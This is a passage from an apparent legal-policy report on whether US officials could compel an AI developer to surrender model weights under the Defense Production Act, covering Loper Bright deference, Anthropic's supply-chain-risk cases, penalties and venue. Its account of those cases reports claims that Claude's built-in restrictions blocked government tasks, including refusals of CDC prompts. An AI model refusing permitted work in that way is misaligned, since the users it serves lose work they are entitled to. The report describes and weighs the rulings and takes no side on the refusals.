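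*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, shows how a court can interpret a word in a statute but leave its application to an agency. The case concerned the environmental report behind the approval of a railway in Utah. Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts review an agency's reading of a statute *de novo*, meaning without deference. Courts therefore decide what it means for such a report to be "detailed", as the law requires, but the agency decides whether a given report has enough detail, which depends mostly on facts. He described the overall approach to reviewing these reports as "Deference".

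The government could try the same division here, conceding that the court defines "allocate" but claiming latitude over whether this order fits the definition. But both sides would agree on the facts, that Larkfield must send a complete copy and keep the original, so they would dispute only what "allocate" means. The environmental law in *Seven County* also required only a report, whereas the copy order would permanently change who controls Wren.

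Courts sometimes defer to officials even when the facts are undisputed. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, decided in March 2026, a unanimous Supreme Court deferred to immigration officials' decision that what happened to a family was not "persecution". But the Court relied on the immigration statute's rules for court review, and the DPA has no comparable rules for Title I orders.

The herring rule shows how much the label matters. The Supreme Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the rule was lawful. In July 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island upheld the rule again, this time because Congress had delegated "a large degree of discretionary authority" to the agency. The fishing companies appealed. In the parallel case in the D.C. Circuit, the Justice Department cited *Seven County* in support of the rule. Mulvey and Pepson object that the real dispute is purely legal: whether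 a power to make boats carry observers includes a power to make them pay for those observers. Mulvey represents the fishing companies, so the objection is not neutral, but Larkfield should expect the government to present a legal question as a matter of agency discretion in the same way.

### A new reading against an old regulation

Commerce could still publish a new reading of "allocate" and ask the court to respect it. Its main problem would be its existing regulations, which treat allocation as a fallback for when rated orders are not enough. A change of view was no great obstacle under *Chevron*, but it counts against the agency under *Skidmore*, and Larkfield could cite the older regulations as the considered view of the officials who run the program.

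A reading that first appeared in the order or in a government brief would get even less weight. In the phone-subsidy case, Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the Court has traditionally given special respect "not to advocacy from the podium" but to consistent and contemporaneous readings. *Loper Bright* also cites *Davies Warehouse Co. v. Bowles* (1944), in which the Court refused to defer to the federal Price Administrator on whether a warehouse was a "public utility" exempt from price controls. The Administrator's view had "hardly seasoned or broadened into a settled administrative practice". The Court interpreted the statute for itself even though the country was at war and the statute was an emergency measure.

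The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), which upheld a federal rule on "ghost guns", the kits and unfinished parts that buyers can quickly turn into working firearms. Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, relied mainly on the words of the Gun Control Act of 1968, but he added that the firearms bureau had for decades treated some unfinished frames as covered. He wrote that the "contemporary and consistent views" of another branch can be evidence of a law's meaning. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Gun Control Act of 1968 — Statutory Interpretation — Context — Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), identifies this as the Court's first use of *Skidmore* since *Loper Bright*.

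The case helps the government because Gorsuch found a new rule consistent with the bureau's older approach, even though it covered a greater variety of products than the bureau had regulated before. He reasoned that the bureau had always accepted that some unfinished parts count. Justice Thomas, dissenting, saw a change of course in the same history. So consistency depends on how broadly one describes the past practice. The government would say that it has long used the DPA to obtain software, and that weights are also software. Larkfield would again answer that buying a product is different from obtaining the technology behind it.

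Larkfield probably has the stronger position on this point. The firearms bureau could produce letters from the early 1990s about parts no more finished than the ones in dispute, and Commerce has nothing similar for trade secrets. The plaintiffs in *VanDerStok* also challenged the whole rule at once, so the government only had to show that the rule was valid for some products. Larkfield would be challenging one order for one file, so the lawfulness of other software orders would not help the government.

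The executive branch benefited from *VanDerStok* again in June 2025, when the Court cited it in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*. The Court held that a power to "convene" a health panel includes a power to appoint its members, and found support in 26 years of practice that began when Congress wrote the provision. Thomas objected that the early practice came before Congress made the panel's recommendations binding. Larkfield could make a similar objection to any practice the government cites from metal rationing. Larkfield's own evidence also has weaknesses, because Commerce issued its regulations decades after Congress passed the DPA, and other agencies have read the act more broadly.

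There is disagreement over how much weight an agency's reading of a statute gets under *Skidmore*. Mulvey and Pepson argue that the reading now matters only as evidence of what the words meant when Congress enacted them. If so, a reading that Commerce adopted in 2026, however careful, would be almost worthless as evidence of what the words meant in 1950. But under *Loper Bright*, a reading may also be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, so a well-documented study by Commerce has some chance of influencing a judge.

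A new Pentagon reading would start from a weaker position than one from Commerce, because the Defense Department does not run the allocation program for industrial goods. Its knowledge is relevant to whether the military needs a copy of Wren and how soon, and the DPA grants discretion over those questions. Courts often defer to the Pentagon's judgments about risk, but that does not require them to defer to its reading of "allocate".

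### The President's own reading

The government might instead have the President sign the order and adopt the broad reading personally. The Supreme Court never settled whether *Chevron* covered a President's own interpretation. The Court defended deference in *Chevron* partly on the ground that agencies answer to the public through the President, which supports deferring to the President too. But *Chevron* concerned agencies with technical expertise, and a President may issue an order overnight without studying the issue.

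Specialized courts had a separate tradition of restraint. In trade cases, the Federal Circuit would intervene in a President's decision only for a "clear misconstruction" of the statute, a serious procedural error or action outside the delegated power. A government lawyer could argue that *Loper Bright* leaves this approach intact, because section 706 of the APA applies to agencies and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not one. But Roberts also based his opinion on the courts' constitutional duty to say what the law is, which does not depend on the APA. In the tariff case, the justices interpreted IEEPA for themselves even though the President had adopted a reading of it.

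A presidential signature would help the government more on the discretionary questions. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review how a President uses discretion granted by statute. Larkfield could ask a court to review whether Commerce gave adequate reasons for finding the order necessary to national defense, but it might get no such review if the President made the finding. Larkfield could still argue that the order was not an allocation.

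### Whether deference has ended

The outcomes so far do not support the claim, sometimes made by both critics and admirers of *Loper Bright*, that the case ended deference to agencies. Craig, a law professor at the University of Kansas, studied decisions that cited the case in its first six months, up to December 27, 2024. She included all 111 from the federal courts of appeals and the 121 from district courts that seriously engaged with it, leaving out roughly 150 that mentioned it only in passing. She also collected 10 Supreme Court and 28 state court decisions.

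The results depended heavily on the type of agency action. When challengers attacked a new rule directly, courts fully upheld it in 6 decisions and blocked it, struck it down or sent it back in 31, so the challengers succeeded 83.8% of the time. Courts upheld 54 agency orders, a category that includes permits and enforcement actions, and found 22 wholly or partly invalid, so the government won 71% of the time. Leaving out criminal cases and prisoners' petitions, the government won 62.8% of the time overall.

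These figures cannot show how much *Loper Bright* changed. The study has no matching sample from the *Chevron* years, and Craig thinks courts would have rejected many of the rules anyway. Several of the losses also came from separate suits over the same few rules, including the Biden administration's rule applying sex discrimination law to gender identity in schools.

The government usually wins when courts review agency orders. Craig suggests this is because orders mostly reflect the daily running of a program, while rules are more likely to take a statute in a new direction. The copy order would be an order in form, but it would take the statute in a new direction, as rules tend to do. An order telling Larkfield to serve the Pentagon first is the kind that courts routinely uphold. Craig warns that if courts keep favoring old uses of statutes over new ones, agencies may lose almost all ability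 to apply old statutes to new problems.

Two of the decisions she lists concern national security, and the government won only one of them. In *China Unicom v. FCC*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the cancellation of a Chinese company's permission to offer phone service in the United States. The statute did not mention cancellation, but the court thought that a power to grant permission implied a power to withdraw it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit ruled against sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Treasury had imposed the sanctions under IEEPA, and the court held that software nobody can own or alter is not "property" under that act. Larkfield owns Wren's weights, so it could not rely on that holding, but the court did refuse to stretch an emergency statute to fit new software despite the agency's claims about security.

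Some judges have reached the same results without *Chevron*. After *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told several appeals courts to reconsider rulings that had relied on deference. In a labor case, the Fifth Circuit again ruled for the agency, and Judge Andrew Oldham complained in dissent, "Same reasoning, same result, different day." The D.C. Circuit also ruled for the agency again in an energy case. The agencies' readings may have been the best ones all along, or judges may be reluctant to abandon conclusions they have already reached. Judges reviewing a copy order would have no earlier ruling to protect.

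The Ninth Circuit, where a California developer would probably sue, has gone furthest in giving initial weight to agencies' readings of statutes. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a panel began with whether an immigration board's reading deserved respect under *Skidmore*, rather than with the statute. Judge Patrick Bumatay, joined by two colleagues, called this "Chevron deference by another name". Because *Seven County* has since confirmed that courts review legal questions without deference, Larkfield could ask a trial judge to start with the word "allocate" before considering Commerce's view.

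## How courts reviewed the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic

No court has interpreted "allocate" in a case about an AI model. Two lawsuits Anthropic brought over its designation as a supply chain risk are the closest available test of how judges treat a new use of a security statute against an AI developer. Anthropic won one and lost the other on largely the same facts. Both cases concerned the government's refusal to buy from a company, while a demand for model weights would force a company to hand them over. The cases are therefore better evidence of how judges handle security claims than of whether the copy order would survive.

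### One decision, two lawsuits

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3, 2026, under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, originated in a 2010 law and lets the Defense Secretary keep risky suppliers out of sensitive military information systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one suit there and another in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

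The San Francisco suit also attacked Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts of February 27. Besides announcing the designation, Hegseth's post forbade any company that does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The two cases then moved in opposite directions:

- March 26: Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the designation and both posts. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.
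- April 8: The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but agreed to move quickly.
- August 27: Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims.
- September 25: The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.
- October 13: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

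That request was still pending on November 20, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the D.C. case as ongoing in mid-November and recorded no settlement. In the Ninth Circuit, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of the preliminary injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

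Together, the two decisions left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but barred it from enforcing Hegseth's wider boycott. Lin also stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban.

### What counts as a supply chain risk

Congress defined "supply chain risk" separately in each statute, and the definitions differ in a few words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
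|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
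| Did Anthropic fit? | Lin: no | Katsas and Rao: yes. Henderson: no |

The Pentagon set out its case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official then negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on its restrictions, and that this met the definition in § 3252. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

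Lin held that § 3252 is directed at covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A Senate committee said in 2010 that it was worried about counterfeit or malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Lin also thought the government's reading would make Congress's limits on the power meaningless, because a supplier could become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn over contract terms.

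Lin then found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Under § 3252, the Secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones the department considered. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase without discussing any alternatives. The six identical notices he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any either. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead. The government argued that these errors were harmless. Lin disagreed because the skipped steps were the main safeguards in the statute.

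The Pentagon's reasons had also shifted. On March 17, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk in future updates. He had also emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In Lin's view, Hegseth's threat to use the DPA also counted against the government, because it was so hard to reconcile with the designation.

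In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision under § 4713. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and that a recent dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

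Anthropic had argued that the 2018 act covers only people with hostile intentions. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, explains the majority's response in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the majority considered Anthropic's conduct and disregarded its motives.

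Henderson used the same rules of construction, along with the act's history, to reach the opposite result. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

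### Text, deference and two views of the risk

The difference in wording between the two definitions explains much of the split. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, while "any person" and "manipulate" do not, so Katsas, who was reading the broader words, could have agreed with everything Lin wrote about § 3252 and still ruled for the Pentagon. But Henderson read the same broader words and found that they required bad intent. Both definitions open with sabotage and malicious functions, and the harder question was whether those examples limit the general words that follow.

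Larkfield would face a similar question about "allocate", which it wants a court to read in light of metal rationing and the lapsed requisition title. A judge who followed the D.C. Circuit majority's approach might give that history little weight. That would not necessarily hurt Larkfield, because although the dictionary definition of "manipulate" favored the Pentagon, the definition of "allocate" would probably favor Larkfield.

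Deference explains less of the split than it might seem to. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security, but by CCIA's account it interpreted the statute for itself, at length. That is roughly the approach *Loper Bright* calls for, and Lin's was much the same. When the government asked her to defer to its predictions about supply chain risk, she answered that even maximum deference could not help without some articulable reason to suspect covert sabotage.

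The judges differed more over what the Pentagon had to show. At the argument in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in its vendor were enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin thought distrust was not enough, because many defense software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having questioned the department and criticized its terms in public.

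Lin and Katsas also considered different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude, and the undisputed evidence was that the company cannot access a deployed model and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Katsas was concerned with limits that Anthropic builds in openly, which can exist without a back door. Lin had discounted one example of such limits, Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

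Lin cited neither the major questions doctrine nor *Loper Bright*. According to CCIA, Katsas and Henderson disagreed about dictionary meanings, rules of construction and legislative history. Neither doctrine appears to have decided either case. The major questions doctrine would have fit poorly because the executive branch routinely chooses suppliers.

Some of the arguments still resembled major questions arguments. In its request for rehearing, Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Lin treated the breadth of the claimed power as a reason to read § 3252 narrowly, without relying on a special doctrine. Larkfield could make that argument to a judge who dislikes the major questions doctrine.

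### The free speech and due process claims

Anthropic argued in both courts that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its views, and Lin agreed. To win, the company had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government answered that this was a contract dispute that involved no speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms silently.

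The record made that hard to believe. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance and praised its work. The record contains no supply chain concern from before the dispute became public. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's rights under the contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company from the measures.

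The D.C. Circuit majority held instead that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The two rulings are partly compatible, because Lin also reviewed posts by the President and Hegseth, which included insults, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713. They still conflict over why Hegseth signed the March 3 determination.

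A retaliation claim depends on evidence of this kind, and Larkfield might have none if officials ordered a copy of Wren for a stated military purpose and kept quiet about the company's politics. Larkfield would at least avoid the test courts apply when the government acts as an employer or a customer, which is more forgiving to the government. The Pentagon wanted that test, but Lin refused to apply it because the measures went far beyond ending a contract. A compulsory order for weights resembles a customer's decision even less.

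Neither ruling settles whether the government may force a developer to retrain a model. Nobody had ordered Anthropic to build anything, and Lin did not rule on the company's separate argument that the government had discriminated based on viewpoint.

The due process claim concerned when Anthropic was entitled to respond. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it finally takes away a protected interest, unless there is an emergency. Lin found such an interest in the combination of an official label that damaged Anthropic's reputation and the loss of its right to compete for government work. She thought an earlier hearing would have mattered because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. She relied on *Hesai Technology*, a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier that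 required the Pentagon to give notice and a chance to respond before listing a firm as a Chinese military company.

The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's version of the claim because the department had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. The 2018 act normally requires advance notice, but it helped the government by letting an agency head delay notice for an "urgent national security interest". Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that Hegseth skipped notice that Congress required.

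Larkfield should have an easier time with this claim than Anthropic did. The weights are its property, so it would not need to prove damage to its reputation. A hearing after delivery would also be much less useful than one before it, because nobody could be sure of retrieving every copy. The government would argue that the matter was urgent. In Anthropic's case, Lin wanted evidence of urgency, and found it significant that the government had put its entire record on the public docket while suggesting that secrecy justified the lack of notice.

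### Why the claim against the President failed

Anthropic lost one claim outright in San Francisco, its ultra vires claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin accepted that *Youngstown* lets a court block agencies from carrying out a presidential order with no legal basis, but she held that Anthropic had not shown this was such an order. The company had mentioned four procurement statutes and Congress's control over spending only in passing, and it had not claimed a violation of any of the statutes. Under *Dalton v. Specter*, a complaint that the President exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic needed to show that Trump had clearly exceeded any background constitutional authority, and it had not.

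The defeat did Anthropic little harm. Lin had already found the President's order retaliatory, and she also ruled against nine agencies that had carried out the cutoff, citing a provision of the APA that bars agencies from issuing sanctions or orders without legal authority. The claim failed against five other agencies because they had taken only interim steps.

Larkfield would have a better ultra vires claim against the copy order. Presidents can plausibly claim some inherent authority over which products their agencies use, but *Youngstown* leaves them very little over a private company's property. But if the President cited the DPA, the government would invoke *Dalton* and argue that the dispute is statutory, so Larkfield would be unwise to mention the statutes only in passing.

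### From refusing to buy to forcing a handover

Neither court questioned the government's wide freedom to choose its suppliers. Lin's preliminary injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means. When the D.C. Circuit denied a stay in April, it objected to making the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor" during an armed conflict, and weighed this against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Under a copy order, the government would be forcing a relationship on an unwilling party, and a ruling for Larkfield would not require the military to use anything.

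The same passage could also hurt developers. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology" in wartime, and a government lawyer defending an order for a copy of a model's weights would quote those words.

The September ruling would also help the government show that it needs a copy of the weights. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or restrict critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage anything. If that is right, holding the weights would remove part of the risk. The argument is stronger against Larkfield than it was against Anthropic, because Larkfield runs Wren on its own machines and could actually switch it off. But even if the government needs a copy, §§ 3252 and 4713 do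 not authorize it to take one, since they let it exclude a supplier's products rather than seize them.

A copy would not resolve every concern either. The Pentagon told Lin that Anthropic might poison a model before delivery, and any hidden flaw would come with the weights. If the government demanded Claude's weights after calling Anthropic too untrustworthy to supply the military, it would have to explain why it now wanted the product. It could coherently answer that it would test and retrain the model itself, but Lin's treatment of the DPA threat suggests that a skeptical judge would question that explanation closely.

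Her ruling also shows how much the paperwork can matter. Michael's memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth had publicly announced the result, and government lawyers later abandoned its central claim. A copy order would be much harder to attack as arbitrary if the government had studied the question carefully, explained its reasons consistently and discussed alternatives (such as inspecting Wren at Larkfield's offices), though the order would still have to fall within the meaning of "allocate".

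An order may do damage before a court rules on it, even if the government cannot defend it. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the boycott, but they would not agree to an injunction against it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

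Perhaps the most practical consequence is that the government might not need an emergency demand to get the weights, because it could require their delivery in its contracts. That would fit the June memorandum on military AI. If Larkfield refused, the Pentagon could decline to buy from it. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of § 4713, the Pentagon might also be able to exclude Larkfield for keeping control of a model the military depends on, whatever Larkfield's reasons. Anthropic warns in its rehearing petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

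The pressure this creates depends on the developer's business. The § 4713 exclusion lets contractors keep using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon, so a company with few military sales could accept exclusion. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures, including the boycott, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. A developer facing losses on that scale might agree to hand over its weights, and then no court would decide whether the government could have compelled it to.

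## Who can sue, in which court, and whether to comply first

The example copy order gives Larkfield until 5 p.m. on Friday to deliver Wren's weights. The company can deliver them, refuse and wait for the government to enforce the order, or sue before the deadline. Suing first is usually the best choice, because nobody can reliably take back a copy. But the suit's success depends heavily on technical rules about who can sue, whom they can sue and in which court, and a developer with the better reading of "allocate" could still lose on one of them.

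### How long Larkfield has to answer

The time to respond depends on how officials classify the order. Under Commerce's regulations (15 C.F.R. § 700.13), a company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO-rated order and 10 for a DX-rated order. If officials place the order for emergency preparedness, the limit can be as short as six hours. If the copy order arrived on Monday as an ordinary rated order, the delivery date would come before Larkfield had to answer.

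Allocation orders are stricter than rated orders because the recipient must accept them and cannot rely on the grounds for refusing a rated order. A company that cannot fully comply must tell Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can until Commerce changes the order. The government would probably use an allocation order to demand a copy of the weights, since its best argument for getting one rests on the allocation authority.

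Larkfield could ask Commerce for a hardship exception, but the request would not suspend its duty to comply. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that people suing under the APA can skip an agency's internal appeal unless a statute requires it, or the agency's rules both require it and suspend the decision in the meantime. Commerce's rules do not suspend the decision, so Larkfield could go straight to court.

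### What refusal could cost

Anyone who willfully disobeys an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both (50 U.S.C. § 4513). The general federal sentencing statute (18 U.S.C. § 3571) raises the maximum fine to $200,000 for a company, or to twice the gain or loss the offense caused. A large developer could easily pay $200,000, but its executives would worry more about prison, since the penalty applies to individuals too.

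Other statutes are much harsher. The table gives the maximums in each statute, before inflation adjustments and the general sentencing law.

| Statute | Civil penalty | Criminal penalty for a willful violation |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I and section 705 | None | $10,000 and one year in prison |
| Selective Service Act | None, but the government may take over the plant | $50,000 and three years |
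| IEEPA, 50 U.S.C. § 1705 | $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million and 20 years |
| Export Control Reform Act | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million and 20 years |

IEEPA's civil penalty does not require willfulness, so a developer that misjudged the law in good faith could still owe it. The penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, which could be billions of dollars if officials treated the handover of Wren as the transaction. That gives the government a reason to cite IEEPA even though the statute fits an American company's weights poorly.

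The government can enforce a DPA order without prosecuting anyone, by asking a court to order compliance under section 706 of the act (50 U.S.C. § 4556). The same remedy appears in the Federal Emergency Management Agency's DPA rules. An injunction is probably a greater threat than the fine, because a company that defied it would be in contempt of court, and judges can keep raising contempt fines until the company obeys.

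Section 706 provides that an injunction "shall be granted" once the government shows a violation, but a judge may still have discretion to refuse one. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that nearly the same words in an earlier wartime price control law did not take away a judge's usual discretion. Larkfield could also argue that disobeying an unlawful order is not a violation.

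A company that waits for enforcement can normally raise that defense. Congress has sometimes prevented this by creating an exclusive route for challenges. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had broken wartime price limits. They could not attack the limits at trial because they had not used the special court created for such challenges. The DPA has no such route for Title I orders today. But waiting would still put Larkfield's managers at personal risk. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Court held that a defendant who knows about a legal duty can violate it willfully even while sincerely believing that the law is unconstitutional. A prosecutor would make the same argument about managers who understood the order and thought it invalid.

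### Complying under protest

Complying is much safer. Section 707 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. § 4557) protects a company from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Suppose Larkfield had promised a publisher never to pass on a model trained on the publisher's archive. If it delivered Wren under the copy order and the publisher sued, it could use section 707 as a defense. If the DPA lapsed, section 4513's penalties would end but this protection would remain.

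This immunity does not cover the company's own losses, though. Chemical companies that had made Agent Orange for the military under DPA orders later settled with veterans who said it had harmed them, and two of the companies asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, explaining that section 707 gives companies immunity but does not promise reimbursement. If the Pentagon's copy of Wren leaked, section 707 would protect Larkfield from some lawsuits but would not compensate it for the harm from competitors running the model.

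Rozenshtein reported that Charlie Bullock expected Anthropic, if it resisted a DPA order, to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. That approach works well for the access order, because Larkfield could serve the Pentagon first for a week and stop if it won. Complying first with the copy order would work badly, because delivering the file gives the government nearly everything it wanted. Larkfield could comply with part of that order, for instance by offering inspections or priority access, while asking a judge to suspend the delivery.

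If Larkfield does hand over the weights, it should object in writing. Otherwise, the government might argue that the company gave them up voluntarily and has no claim for a taking of its property.

Courts generally do not require a company to break a law before challenging it. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court wrote that plaintiffs normally need not "bet the farm" in this way. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Court let a couple challenge an EPA order to restore wetlands on their property before the agency had tried to enforce it, partly because their potential penalties grew while they waited.

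### Who is harmed, and whom to sue

Larkfield would have standing, meaning an injury that a court can remedy, because it would lose exclusive control of its property. Few others would, since customers could keep using Wren as before and shareholders generally cannot sue over an injury to their company. The copy order could therefore go unreviewed if Larkfield chose not to fight it.

Many developers keep their weights on rented machines, so the government might instead order the cloud company that owns the machines to copy the file. The cloud company would have section 707's protection and much less reason to resist. Larkfield could still sue as the owner of the weights if it found out in time. It could reduce the risk by encrypting the stored weights and holding the keys itself, or by making its host promise to warn it of any government demand that the host may lawfully disclose.

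The usual claim would be under the APA, against the Commerce Secretary or whichever official signed the order. The APA waives the government's immunity from suits that seek something other than money, and lets a court set aside an order that exceeds an agency's statutory authority. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA sections that govern how agencies make rules and hold hearings (50 U.S.C. § 4559, exempting them from 5 U.S.C. §§ 551–559). The exemption does not mention the sections on judicial review (5 U.S.C. §§ 701–706).

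Unlike the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Export Control Reform Act also exempts the government's functions from the judicial review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A company challenging an export order must usually rely on the Constitution or claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers (an ultra vires claim). This makes export controls harder to challenge than DPA orders, even when their legal basis is weaker.

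A copy order signed by the President would complicate Larkfield's case, because the President is not an "agency" under the APA. Larkfield would sue the officials carrying out the order, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. But some judges have held that the APA does not cover an agency that is merely carrying out a power Congress gave the President. Under that view, Larkfield would need an ultra vires claim.

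The Supreme Court made ultra vires claims against agencies harder in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the agency must have acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute, and that the challenger must have no other adequate way to get review. He compared these claims to a Hail Mary pass. Larkfield could satisfy the second condition if the APA did not apply, but would have trouble with the first. The DPA's clearest prohibition is on controlling a material's general distribution without special findings, and an order for a single copy does not control general distribution.

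Larkfield would answer that the Court was discussing agencies, and that a president who takes private property without authority violates the Constitution, as in *Youngstown*. The government would call this an ordinary disagreement about the word "allocate". That argument is a serious risk for Larkfield, because a judge who thought Larkfield's reading somewhat better might still find no specific prohibition. Who signs the order could matter as much as what it says, because an order that Commerce issued in its own name would avoid the problem.

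### Which court

A company would usually challenge a DPA order in federal district court. Larkfield could sue where it has its headquarters or in Washington, D.C., and would probably choose based on the precedents in each place.

Other statutes require challenges to be filed in one particular court, and a company that files elsewhere may lose weeks it can't spare. Anthropic had to split its challenge to the supply chain designations between two courts, and in the tariff litigation the Supreme Court dismissed one case because it belonged in the Court of International Trade. If a copy order cited several statutes, Larkfield would be wise to file in every court that might have exclusive jurisdiction, since a second filing is a small burden compared with missing a deadline.

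The government could also argue that a rated order becomes a contract once the company accepts it, so any dispute is about the contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the United States. That would hurt Larkfield because, except in disputes over government bidding, that court mostly awards money and cannot normally block an order. The government's argument has become stronger since 2025, when the Supreme Court twice relied on similar reasoning in emergency rulings that let the administration stop paying research and education grants.

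*Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982) would support Larkfield in suing in district court. In that case, a navigation technology company sued to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data. The government said the dispute arose from its contracts with the company, but the D.C. Circuit kept the case in district court because the company was relying on rights that existed apart from any contract and was not asking for money. Larkfield would likewise argue that no statute obliges it to hand over the weights. Its case would be stronger if it sued before accepting the order, since its acceptance would be the government's best evidence of a contract.

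### When a threat is ripe for court

A court can normally review an agency's action under the APA only once the action is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and the decision must have legal consequences. A signed order to deliver a copy of the weights by a set date easily meets this test.

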